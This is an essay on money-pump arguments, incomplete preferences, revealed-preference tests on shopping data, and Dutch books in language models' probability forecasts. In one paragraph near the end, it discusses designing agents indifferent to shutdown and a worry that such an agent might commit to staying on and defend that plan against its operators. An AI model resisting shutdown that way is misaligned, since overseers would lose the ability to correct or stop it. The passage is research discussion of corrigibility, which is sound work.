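Wentworth proposed that such an agent should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. He had in mind a committee whose members each have a veto, so that it changes course only when nobody objects. In the souring case, the woman keeps A because she doesn't prefer B to it. In the sweetening case, she refuses B for the same reason, so the recruiter never offers her A+ and she misses out on the dollar.

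Under Thornley's first rule, an agent that has turned down some option X will not choose anything it considers worse than X. In the souring case, the woman may keep A. If she takes B instead, she has turned down A, so she must refuse A− and stay with B. In the sweetening case, she may still refuse B and keep A, because the rule applies only to past offers and nobody has yet offered her A+.

An agent that follows this rule never has to act against a strict preference if it knows the coming offers, plans by backward induction, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it passes up X to reach a choice between Y and Z. It would do this only if at least one of them was not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires it to take Z. It cannot prefer Y to Z, because then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X and it would not have passed up X. The rule therefore only settles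 choices that the agent's preferences leave open, whereas keeping to a plan with cyclic preferences can require acting against a strict preference.

Thornley later replaced this rule with the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule for agents with several probability functions. The new rule represents a gap as a disagreement among several utility functions. For the woman, one function might rank every version of the accountant's job above the musician's job, while another ranks them all below it. Both rank A+ above A, and A above A−. The rule excludes a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result that is at least as good according to every function and better according to at least one. The agent may choose any sequence that remains.

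- In the souring case, the possible results are A, B and A−. Both functions rank A above A−, so she may keep A, or take B and stop.
- In the sweetening case, the possible results are A, B and A+. Both functions rank A+ above A, so she must accept the swap to B. She may then keep B or take A+.

Sami Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, also compares whole plans, but it works directly with the agent's preferences. It develops a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015). Bradley holds that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, only Suzumura consistent. Suzumura consistency forbids any loop of "at least as good as" that contains a strict preference, so it still excludes the standard cycle.

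Under Bradley's rule, an agent first discards every option it likes less than another. It then discards any option it considers exactly as good as one it has discarded, and repeats this step if necessary. Petersen applies the procedure to plans and adds that the agent may not pick a plan if an earlier comparison favoured another acceptable plan.

In the souring case, this excludes the plan that ends with A−, because keeping A is better. If the woman takes B, she can't later trade it for A−, even though she has no preference between A− and B. In the sweetening case, keeping A is worse than the plan that ends with A+, so she accepts B and may then keep it or trade it for A+.

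| Rule | Possible results when A− is on offer | Possible results when A+ is on offer |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B or A− (a leak) | A (a leak), B or A+ |
| Wentworth's | A | A (a leak) |
| Thornley's first rule | A or B | A (a leak), B or A+ |
| Caprice Rule | A or B | B or A+ |
| Petersen's | A or B | B or A+ |

Petersen proves that if an agent has stable preferences and follows his rule, it never settles on a plan worse than another it had available, and he extends the result to agents that are uncertain what will happen. Ordinary backward induction doesn't guarantee this for an agent that can't rank some of its options, because it compares only the options at each step.

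These rules allow some switching. If the swaps are free, the woman can go from A to B and back as often as she likes. If each swap costs a dollar, she may pay to move from A to B, but she may not pay again to return, because she would then have A and two dollars less. She needs only to remember what she gave up to obey this restriction, but she has to know that A+ is coming to gain the extra dollar in the sweetening case.

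### Thornley's case against coherence theorems

Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. An agent that cannot rank some options but follows the Caprice Rule is a counterexample. When it knows its future offers, it is coherent in the sense that it avoids dominated strategies, but not in the sense that its preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility.

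He also examines the theorems that people cite for the claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems all show that preferences satisfying certain axioms have a utility representation, but none of them is about dominated strategies. Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies. It shows, roughly, that an agent's policy for responding to observations avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent needs them.

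Gustafsson offers money pumps for all the axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If his argument for completeness fails, the others don't apply to an agent that cannot rank some options. Thornley adds that money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions about how agents choose.

One critic answered this last point with a small theorem. Suppose an agent names a price for moving between any two states of the world. If nobody can profit by leading it round a loop, then whenever it would pay to move from x to y and from y to z, it would have to be paid to move from z back to x. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but said it rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness, as the critic acknowledged, because an agent that names a price for every move has compared every pair.

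By the end of the exchange, the two agreed about the mathematics. The critic thought it unreasonable to expect an informal summary of a theorem to list every assumption. But completeness is the assumption in dispute, and a summary that omits it leaves readers thinking that the threat of loss alone forces an agent to rank all its options.

### Whether the rules fill the gaps

The main objection to Thornley's conclusion is that his agent will come to act as if it had complete preferences, because its earlier choices restrict its later ones. Writers call this trammelling.

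Wentworth suggested that the Caprice Rule works this way by design. Once the woman has given up A for B, she will always refuse A−, as she would if she preferred B to A−. Further episodes could settle other pairs until no gap is left.

Thornley replied that this would happen only after the agent had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen. He also distinguished always choosing B over A− from preferring it. An agent that prefers B will take opportunities to make B more likely and A− less likely. The woman keeps B only because she once turned down A, so she may have no interest in such opportunities.

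Another commenter proposed that the agent behaves as if it had rolled a die at the start to pick a utility function and then followed it throughout. Thornley thought this sounded right. In both pumps, the proposal gives exactly the results that the Caprice Rule permits. If the woman's function favours accountancy, she keeps A in the souring case and gets A+ in the sweetening case. If it favours music, she ends up with B in both.

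Whether this makes her an expected-utility maximiser depends on how much of her behaviour the utility function has to explain. Thornley describes an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses B+, a better version of B. He took this to be incompatible with complete preferences. His critic replied that an agent that likes A best could make the same trades, since it need not go straight to its favourite. The critic is right about a single run of choices, but as with Shah's construction, it is easy to find a utility function that fits choices we already know.

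Petersen therefore asks for a function that predicts choices across different menus. From A, A+ and B, the woman will choose A+ or B but never A. From A+, B and B+, she may take A+. A ranking that leaves the A options and the B options uncompared predicts both patterns. No complete ranking does, because it would have to treat A+ and B as equally good to predict the first pattern. B+ would then be better than A+, so we would predict that she always takes B+ from the second menu.

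A critic may still object that this matters only for prediction, and that a designer could give the agent the complete ranking instead. That objection is about which agent to build, and it doesn't show that an agent with a gap in its ranking loses anything.

Petersen also denies that carrying out a plan means acquiring a preference. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once it starts walking, we can predict which it will reach. But both were acceptable when it set off, and it might go the other way tomorrow. Wentworth objected that this only moves all the trammelling to the moment when the agent adopts its plan.

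Petersen concedes that some trammelling occurs when an agent discovers options it had never considered. If the woman chooses B over A without imagining that anyone might offer her A−, his extended rule makes her refuse A− when the offer comes. The rule then settles a choice between B and A−, two jobs she can't rank. But he proves that if the options are sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, its choice among the best members of the classes always stays open.

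That proof requires comparability to be transitive, meaning that an agent who can compare x with y and y with z can also compare x with z. Many ordinary gaps in preference don't meet this condition. Mira can compare her present collection with one that has a hundred more marbles and one matchstick fewer. She can presumably also compare that larger collection with the one she would have after trading two of her present marbles for four matchsticks. Yet she can't compare this last collection with what she has now. The limit therefore suits an agent whose options fall into separate groups, comparable within each group but not across groups, better than it suits someone choosing a career.

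The dispute has a practical motive. Thornley hopes to design artificial agents with a preference gap between outcomes in which people shut them down and outcomes in which they stay on, so that the agents won't spend resources to influence which happens. Wentworth worries that such an agent might adopt a plan in which it stays on and then defend that plan against its operators. Petersen answers that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements to prevent this and never relied on gaps alone.

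Thornley himself sees another weakness. An agent usually has reason to protect its preferences. But if it cannot rank x and y, coming to prefer x would never make it choose something it now considers worse, so it seems to have no reason to keep them unranked.

### Commitments that complete preferences

Wentworth originally argued that his committee with vetoes avoids dominated strategies without a utility function. He later decided this was wrong, and he and Lorell argued that such a committee would do better by agreeing in advance to complete its preferences.

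In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the two have to share a pizza. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni if the only route is through anchovy, because Wentworth vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy and Lorell vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. This is the sweetening case, with mushroom as A, anchovy as B and pepperoni as A+.

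They could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. Suppose that without a contract they would get mushroom 40 per cent of the time, anchovy 30 per cent and pepperoni 30 per cent. The contract could move ten points from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni. That would leave mushroom at 30 per cent, anchovy at 30 and pepperoni at 40, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell infer that a single agent with gaps in its preferences would likewise commit itself to a fuller ranking.

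Thornley replied that the contract helps only because the committee follows the veto rule. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and knows that A+ is available will already avoid ending up with A. If it doesn't know, it won't notice that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change. A designer who knows more than the agent might still want to fill the gaps in its preferences, but this is a weaker conclusion than saying that capable agents will fill them themselves.

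Even a designer may gain nothing. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B, and expects no further offers. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, and half the time, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing a better version of what it has is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Making it always choose A, or always choose B, changes nothing. If the offer of A+ has a probability of 0.6 and the offer of B+ has a probability of 0.4, always choosing B reduces the chance of a loss to 0.4. To avoid the loss altogether, the designer would have to let the agent look ahead, and then it could use the Caprice Rule.

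### When A+ is only a possibility

Wentworth objected that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which offers it will get. For example, when he and Lorell decide whether to swap mushroom for anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni.

Thornley answered by treating the swap as a gamble. Suppose an agent that has B has a 50 per cent chance of being offered A+ and would accept with probability p. Swapping A for B then gives the agent a 0.5p chance of A+ and otherwise leaves it with B. It will swap if it prefers this gamble to A. If it has no preference between the two, Thornley says, it may keep A without following a dominated strategy.

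Another participant disagreed. If the offer comes and the agent accepts, swapping gives it A+ instead of A. Otherwise, swapping gives it B, which it doesn't consider worse than A. On this view, an agent should always choose the option that might turn out better and can't turn out worse.

Thornley made the chance of A+, the accountant's job plus an extra dollar, very small. The woman could keep the accountant's job for certain, or accept a gamble that gives her this small chance of A+ and otherwise makes her a musician. If she can't choose between the two careers, it seems unreasonable to say that she must take the gamble because of a tiny chance of an extra dollar.

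He also showed that his critic's principle leads to cyclic preferences. A single coin is enough to construct an example.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Musician for certain | B | B |
| First gamble | B− | A+ |
| Accountant for certain | A | A |
| Second gamble | A− | B+ |

Each row is better than the row below it on one side of the coin, and she can't rank the two on the other side, so the principle tells her to prefer each row to the next. But it also tells her to prefer the last row (the second gamble) to the first (B), because the last row is better on tails and she can't rank the two on heads. The same coin decides every row, so this cycle doesn't rely on matching up the chances differently in each comparison, as the critic suspected Thornley's did.

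The critic had a better argument against agents that choose at random. Suppose an agent keeps A one time in five and otherwise swaps it for B. After half of those swaps, someone offers it A+ for B, and it accepts half of these offers. Its chances are 20 per cent for A, 20 per cent for A+ and 60 per cent for B. If it always swapped A for B, and accepted A+ four times out of five when offered, its chances would be 40 per cent for A+ and still 60 per cent for B. It would have replaced its 20 per cent chance of A with an extra 20 per cent chance of A+.

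The critic later withdrew this objection after deciding that the Caprice Rule would never let the agent keep A. But under Thornley's answer, the agent may keep A when it has no preference between A and the gamble. To avoid the loss, the agent has to use the rule to compare random plans as well as definite ones.

A principle called Stochastic Dominance separates these two arguments. It requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first offers the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers. The random chooser is therefore required to exchange its chances of A for equal chances of A+, but the woman isn't required to give up a certain job as an accountant for a near-certain job as a musician.

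Even Stochastic Dominance is controversial for agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes contains contract A and which contains contract B, and someone adds a dollar to the left envelope. Stochastic Dominance requires the woman to take the left one. A rival principle, Statewise Maximality, permits her to take the right one, because whichever way the coin landed, she doesn't prefer the contents of the left envelope to those of the right. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends Stochastic Dominance against Statewise Maximality in such cases.

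Lederman describes a deeper puzzle in which Mira is offered a coin toss. On heads, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average, she gains one of each, which she would gladly accept as a gift. But she doesn't prefer either result to what she has now, so it is hard to see why she should want to play. Lederman shows that she must nevertheless prefer to play if her preferences satisfy independence and she values a gamble over matchsticks alone, or marbles alone, at its average. Which guaranteed outcomes an agent cannot rank therefore doesn't determine how it should treat gambles, and any rule for avoiding losses under uncertainty needs a further, disputable principle.

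### Losing a dollar without being less rational

Thornley and his critics agree that an agent should avoid ending up with A− when it could have had A. But *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* argues that an agent that can't compare its options can leave itself with A− in this way without being any less rational.

A customer might be unable to rank coffee (A) against tea (B), even when one of them is slightly better than usual. In one café, she turns down an especially good coffee, A+, and takes the tea. The waiter then offers to swap it for an ordinary coffee. To avoid a loss, she must keep the tea. In another café, she turns down an especially good tea, B+, and takes the coffee. The waiter then offers to swap it for an ordinary tea, and to avoid a loss she must keep the coffee.

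In both cafés, her last choice is between the same ordinary coffee and the same ordinary tea. If only taste matters, tea cannot be the more rational choice in one café and coffee in the other. So if a series of choices can be less rational only because one of the choices in it is less rational, a customer who switches is no less rational than one who doesn't.

The paper rejects the obvious reply that the customer should take account of the drink she turned down, arguing that this commits the sunk cost fallacy. Someone deciding whether to finish a half-built canal should ask whether finishing it is worthwhile now, however much the first half cost. The better coffee is no longer available, just as the money spent on the canal can't be recovered. The customer may use the lost coffee to break a deadlock, as she might use a coin, but rationality doesn't require her to.

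The paper supports this with an example in which two parents with identical preferences order a drink for their child. One chooses coffee or tea, and the other decides whether to swap it. The child may end up with a worse version of a drink she could have had, although neither parent could have got a result they preferred by changing only their own choice. The paper argues that if this doesn't make either parent less rational, then one person who makes both choices at different times isn't less rational either.

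This comparison is most convincing for someone who can't bind or guide her later choices, and the paper stipulates that its agent can't do so by resolute choice. A customer who can make a plan and keep to it has an option that the two parents, acting separately, don't have. The sunk-cost objection applies only to rules that take the past into account. A+ isn't a sunk cost in the sweetening case, because it is still available when the woman refuses B.

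Thornley can accept most of the paper's argument. He needs an agent to be able to follow his rule without acting against its preferences, and the paper's argument allows the agent to use options it has refused as a tie-breaker. The argument is more damaging to the money pump for completeness, in which the lost dollar is meant to be evidence that the gap in preferences is irrational. But a customer who switches without any rule can still end up with a worse version of a drink she could have had, so even if she is rational, she isn't coherent in the sense of avoiding such losses.

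## Telling cycles, changes of mind and losses apart in observed choices

An observer usually has only a record of an agent's choices from which to tell whether it has cyclic preferences, keeps changing its mind or is losing value. Economists and psychologists have devised tests for such records. Some tests count cycles and others measure losses, and they can give very different results for the same choices.

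### Two shoppers with one cycle each

Suppose that one week apples cost $2 a kilo and pears cost $1, and the next week the prices are swapped. Nora and Omar each spend $8 a week on fruit.

| | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Buys in week 1 for $8 | 4 kg of apples | 3 kg of apples, 2 kg of pears |
| Buys in week 2 for $8 | 4 kg of pears | 2 kg of apples, 3 kg of pears |
| Cost of the week 2 basket at week 1 prices | $4 | $7 |
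| Cost of the week 1 basket at week 2 prices | $4 | $7 |

In week 1, Nora bought the apples when she could have had the pears for half of what she spent, so economists infer that she prefers the apples. In week 2, she bought the pears when she could have had the apples for half of what she spent, so they infer that she prefers the pears. These two preferences form a cycle. By the same reasoning, Omar has one cycle between his two baskets, so counting cycles does not distinguish the two shoppers.

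Nora could have saved more than Omar. If she had bought the pears in week 1 and the apples in week 2, she would have paid $8 instead of $16 for the same fruit. Omar would have saved only $2 by swapping his baskets between the two weeks.

To write this generally, let xᵗ be the basket that a shopper buys in week t, pᵗ that week's prices, and pᵗ·x the cost of basket x at those prices. Let σ be a reshuffling of the weeks, so that the shopper buys basket x^σ(t) in week t and still buys every basket once. The money pump is the amount that the reshuffling saves:

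Σₜ pᵗ·(xᵗ − x^σ(t)).

For Nora this is (8 − 4) + (8 − 4) = $8, and for Omar it is (8 − 7) + (8 − 7) = $2. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) describes an arbitrageur who sells the shopper the chosen basket each week and buys the other one. After two weeks his stock is unchanged and he has gained the difference between the sale and purchase prices.

The receipts don't show whether Nora wasted money, because that depends on whether she minded which week she got each basket. If she can store fruit and doesn't care when she eats it, she paid twice what she needed to. But if she wanted apples in week 1 and pears in week 2, the cheaper plan would have given her the wrong fruit both times, and she may satisfy the dated-outcome criterion.

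### A pump without a preference cycle

A positive figure doesn't always indicate a cycle. In an example from Lanier and colleagues, a shopper buys one unit each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2. Swapping the two purchases would save her (2 − 4) + (8 − 4) = $2. But she may like these goods more in the festive season, when everyone else does too and prices go up.

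Her purchases don't imply a cycle either. In the festive season she could have afforded the smaller basket, so we can infer that she prefers the larger one. But in the ordinary season she spent $2 and the larger basket cost $4, so we can't infer that she preferred the smaller one. A single utility function can explain both choices. If she values a basket at the product of the two quantities, for example, her best choice is one unit of each good with $2 in the ordinary season, and two of each with $8 in the festive season.

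The pump picks her out because it tests a stricter model. Just as the payments round every loop of trades sum to zero exactly when a function u fits them, no reshuffling saves money exactly when there is a utility function U such that, every week, the shopper's basket maximises

U(x) − pᵗ·x.

This requires her tastes and the value she puts on a dollar to stay the same every week. Ordinary utility maximisation requires only that she pick the best basket available for what she spends. Economists test that weaker claim with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which forbids any chain of baskets in which the shopper chose each basket when she could have afforded the next, and chose the last when the first would have cost less.

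Lanier and colleagues therefore also define a constrained pump, in which the arbitrageur is not allowed to lose money in any round. This pump is zero for any shopper who satisfies GARP. The arbitrageur loses $2 on the festive shopper in the ordinary season, so he can't exploit her under this rule. He makes money from Nora and Omar in both weeks, so their pump values stay at $8 and $2.

### Household groceries

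*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) applied a measure of this kind to real purchases. For each violation of GARP, the money pump index is the amount that could be extracted from the household, divided by what it spent on the baskets involved. Nora's index would be 50 per cent and Omar's 12.5 per cent.

Their data were the food purchases of 494 households over two years from June 1991, recorded by supermarket checkout scanners in a large city in the American Midwest. They combined the purchases into 26 four-week periods, partly so that stocking up on a bargain wouldn't look like a change in consumption. With 26 periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so they searched only for cycles of two, three or four periods. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment under the same title, showed that computing a household's mean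 or median index becomes impractical on large data sets. Lanier and colleagues propose measures that are easier to compute.

Counting cycles makes most of the households look inconsistent. Of the 494, 396 violated GARP at least once, and all but one of these had a cycle of only two periods. But the typical violation was worth about 6 per cent of the household's spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213.

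Echenique and colleagues then asked whether errors in the price data could explain the violations. They had used shelf prices, but some customers paid less with coupons. Assuming price errors about as large as the coupon discounts, they found no violation big enough to reject the hypothesis that the household was rational. Their test rejects too seldom by construction, however, so this result is weaker evidence of rationality than it seems. The test rejected rationality for about one violation in twenty only after they cut the assumed errors to a fifth of their original size.

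Passing GARP isn't strong evidence of stable preferences either. When 494 simulated shoppers divided the same budgets among the goods at random, only three or four violated the axiom. These shoppers had no preferences, yet they produced far fewer cycles than the real households did.

The size of the loss also depends on how it is measured. An older index, by the economist Sydney Afriat, measures the share of a shopper's spending that we would have to disregard for her cycles to disappear. Suppose Priya faces the same prices as Nora and buys 4 kg of apples in week 1, then 2.6 kg of apples and 2.7 kg of pears in week 2, spending $8 each time. Her second basket would have cost $7.90 in week 1, and her first would have cost $4 in week 2. Her pump is $0.10 + $4 = $4.10, or about 26 per cent of her spending. Her waste by Afriat's index is just over 1 per cent, because disregarding 10 cents in week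 1 is enough to break the cycle. In the grocery data, the median for cycles of two periods was 2.4 per cent by Afriat's index and 6 per cent by the money pump index.

Echenique and colleagues argue that a shopper who switches between two utility functions will have a positive money pump index even when prices barely move, and that the index will be larger the more the two functions differ. They therefore take the small values they found as evidence that households' tastes were stable. To check, they looked at ice cream, which people want more of in summer. If tastes changed with the seasons, cycles between summer and winter should have had a high index. The average was 1.5 per cent, lower than the 2.2 per cent for cycles between winter and spring.

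This argument depends on the direction in which prices move. Suppose a man wants only apples in week 1 and only pears in week 2, and buys 4 kg each time. If the fruit he wants costs $1.01 a kilo each week and the other costs $1, swapping the two purchases between weeks would save him 8 cents, and he appears to have a cycle. If the prices are reversed, the swap would cost him 8 cents, and he appears consistent even though his taste has changed in the same way. Echenique and colleagues note that grocery prices tend to be lower when demand peaks, which could have hidden this kind of change in the demand for ice cream.

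### Random rankings

Psychologists usually study cycles by asking people to choose repeatedly between pairs of options. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show how this can mislead with the example of a student who regularly offers his supervisor a choice of two places to meet. She always picks the nearer place, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over many meetings, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two times in three. The student wrongly suspects that her preferences are cyclic.

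An agent that draws a ranking at random before each choice produces the same pattern. Suppose it draws ABC, BCA or CAB (best to worst) with equal probability. These are the rankings the three groups of voters held when majority rule produced a cycle.

| Ranking drawn | Choice between A and B | Choice between B and C | Choice between C and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | B | A |
| BCA | B | B | C |
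| CAB | A | C | C |

The agent picks A over B two times in three, and does the same with B over C and C over A, although its ranking is transitive every time it chooses. In an influential 1969 study, the psychologist Amos Tversky counted a person as preferring whichever option they picked more than half the time. By that rule, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is the standard cycle. Applying the rule means treating the agent's changes of mind as noise around one fixed set of preferences.

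Regenwetter and colleagues use a test that allows for changes of mind. Write P(A, B) for the probability that the agent picks A over B. If every choice comes from some ranking, then

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1,

and the same must hold for any three options in any order. This is the triangle inequality. To see why it holds, note that a ranking with A above B and B above C must also have A above C. The probability of drawing a ranking with both of the first two features is at least P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1, so P(A, C) can't be smaller than that.

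An agent that always follows a fixed cycle of preferences scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 and fails. The agent with random rankings scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1 and just passes. Someone who picks A over B and B over C nine times in ten, and A over C seven times in ten, scores 1.1 and fails. No mixture of rankings could produce those choices, even though they meet Tversky's standard.

The test can't identify every cycle. Suppose an agent always has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A but picks the wrong option by mistake one time in three. It will pick A over B, B over C and C over A two times in three each, exactly like the agent with random rankings, so choices between pairs can't distinguish the two agents, however many we observe. Passing the test therefore shows that changing rankings could explain the choices, but not that they do.

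### What people's choices show

Tversky had selected eight people from a group of eighteen because they seemed prone to cycles. Each chose 20 times between every pair of five gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of the eight broke at least one triangle inequality, as small samples often will by chance, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled choices from many people. Twelve broke the inequalities, and four of those did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce.

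They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students they had not selected in advance. The students chose among updated versions of Tversky's gambles, among gambles with equal average payoffs, and among gambles for prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Of the 54 sets of choices, two violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student.

Counting cycles instead would have picked out different people. That student's choices contained 29 cyclic triples with one set of gambles and 46 with another. Twelve sets of choices that passed the test contained more than 29 cyclic triples, and six of those twelve sets broke no inequality.

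The number of cycles is also a poor guide to how far someone is from having a consistent ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who prefers the higher of any two integers from 0 to 101, except that he prefers 0 to 2. He has one cycle, through 0, 1 and 2. If his only exception were that he preferred 0 to 101, he would have 100 cycles, because each number in between would complete one. In both cases, reversing a single preference would remove every cycle.

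They conclude that there is little evidence of cyclic preferences in people. Their test could have found some, since in simulations it rejected about three quarters of randomly generated patterns that no mixture of rankings could produce. The result is still limited by the available experiments, which forced people to pick one option from each pair. Nobody could express indifference or a preferential gap, and a person with either may have chosen at random. The test also assumes that each choice is independent of the others, which is why experimenters put unrelated gambles in between.

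### Changing rankings can still leak

An agent that passes the triangle test can still lose value. Suppose the agent with random rankings has a ticket for A on a fixed date. A trader offers to swap it for C, then C for B, and then B for A, charging $1 per swap and repeating any offer the agent refuses. The agent draws a new ranking for each offer, would pay a dollar for whatever it currently ranks higher, and doesn't plan ahead.

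The changeable agent accepts each offer with probability 2/3, so each swap takes an average of 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5 offers, and a full loop of three swaps takes 4.5. The agent then has A again and $3 less. An agent with fixed cyclic preferences would complete the loop in three offers. The trader therefore earns an average of about 67 cents per offer from the changeable agent and $1 per offer from the cyclic one.

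An agent can pass the test more comfortably and still be led round the loop. One that tosses a coin between the rankings ABC and CBA picks each option in a pair half the time, so it scores only 0.5, yet the same trader can lead it round in six offers on average. Keeping the ranking ABC protects an agent that starts with A, because it then refuses the first offer however often the trader repeats it.

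The supervisor's rankings change as often as the ticket holder's, but she doesn't lose value. She has a meeting between one choice and the next, so each time she benefits from having the place that suits her that day. The ticket holder gives up B and C before getting anything from them.

### Dutch books in language models' stated probabilities

The same difficulty arises when researchers test beliefs. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the probabilities that language models give when asked about future events. They used three tests, each with ten scenarios based on questions from a forecasting benchmark.

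- Extensionality: the model should give the same probability to two descriptions of the same event.
- Monotonicity: if one event can happen only if another does, the model shouldn't give the narrower event the higher probability. Each scenario had six events, one inside another.
- Normalization: the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1.

They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and an older model, Qwen 2.5 32B. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and test. Gemini, for example, gave a 50 per cent chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election and 55 per cent that someone else would. It also gave a 60 per cent chance that Russia would control at least 70 per cent of Donbass on a certain date, but an 80 per cent chance that it would control at least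 75 per cent. A bookmaker could sell Gemini a ticket on the narrower event for 80 cents, buy one from it on the broader event for 60 cents, and make at least 20 cents.

When the related questions were asked in the same chat, the failure rate fell sharply for all three models, to 10 per cent for Gemini and one in 30 scenarios for Gemma.

Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but don't keep the same beliefs from one chat to the next. That would make them like the agent with random rankings. A model that formed a new, coherent set of probabilities in each chat would pass these tests within a chat and fail them across chats. But a model can see its earlier answers in the same chat, so it can subtract an earlier answer of 50 from 100 without a settled view of the election. Consistency within a chat is therefore only weak evidence of stable beliefs.

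Some of the apparent failures may not be failures. One pair of questions is about whether courts will "block" certain restrictions on postal voting and whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. The study treats these as the same event, but a court can block a rule for a time without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70 per cent for blocking and 60 per cent for striking down could be coherent.

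Filbry and colleagues record only whether a Dutch book exists, not how large the error is, because a bookmaker who can make any profit can make it as large as he likes by multiplying all the stakes. Gemini's answers about the election cost it 5 cents on a pair of $1 tickets and would cost it $50,000 on a pair of $1 million tickets.

That is a good reason if the question is whether the stated probabilities obey the laws of probability, but a weaker reason to ignore the size of a violation altogether. Asked about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, Gemini gave a 35 per cent chance that it would happen by a certain date and an 88 per cent chance that it would not. Someone who bought a $1 ticket on each outcome at those prices would lose 23 cents. For the same stake, that is more than four times the loss from the election error, yet each counts as one violation. Counting them equally hides this difference,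 as counting cycles hid the difference between Nora and Omar. Dividing the loss by the stake would show it, much as the money pump index divides a household's loss by what it spent.
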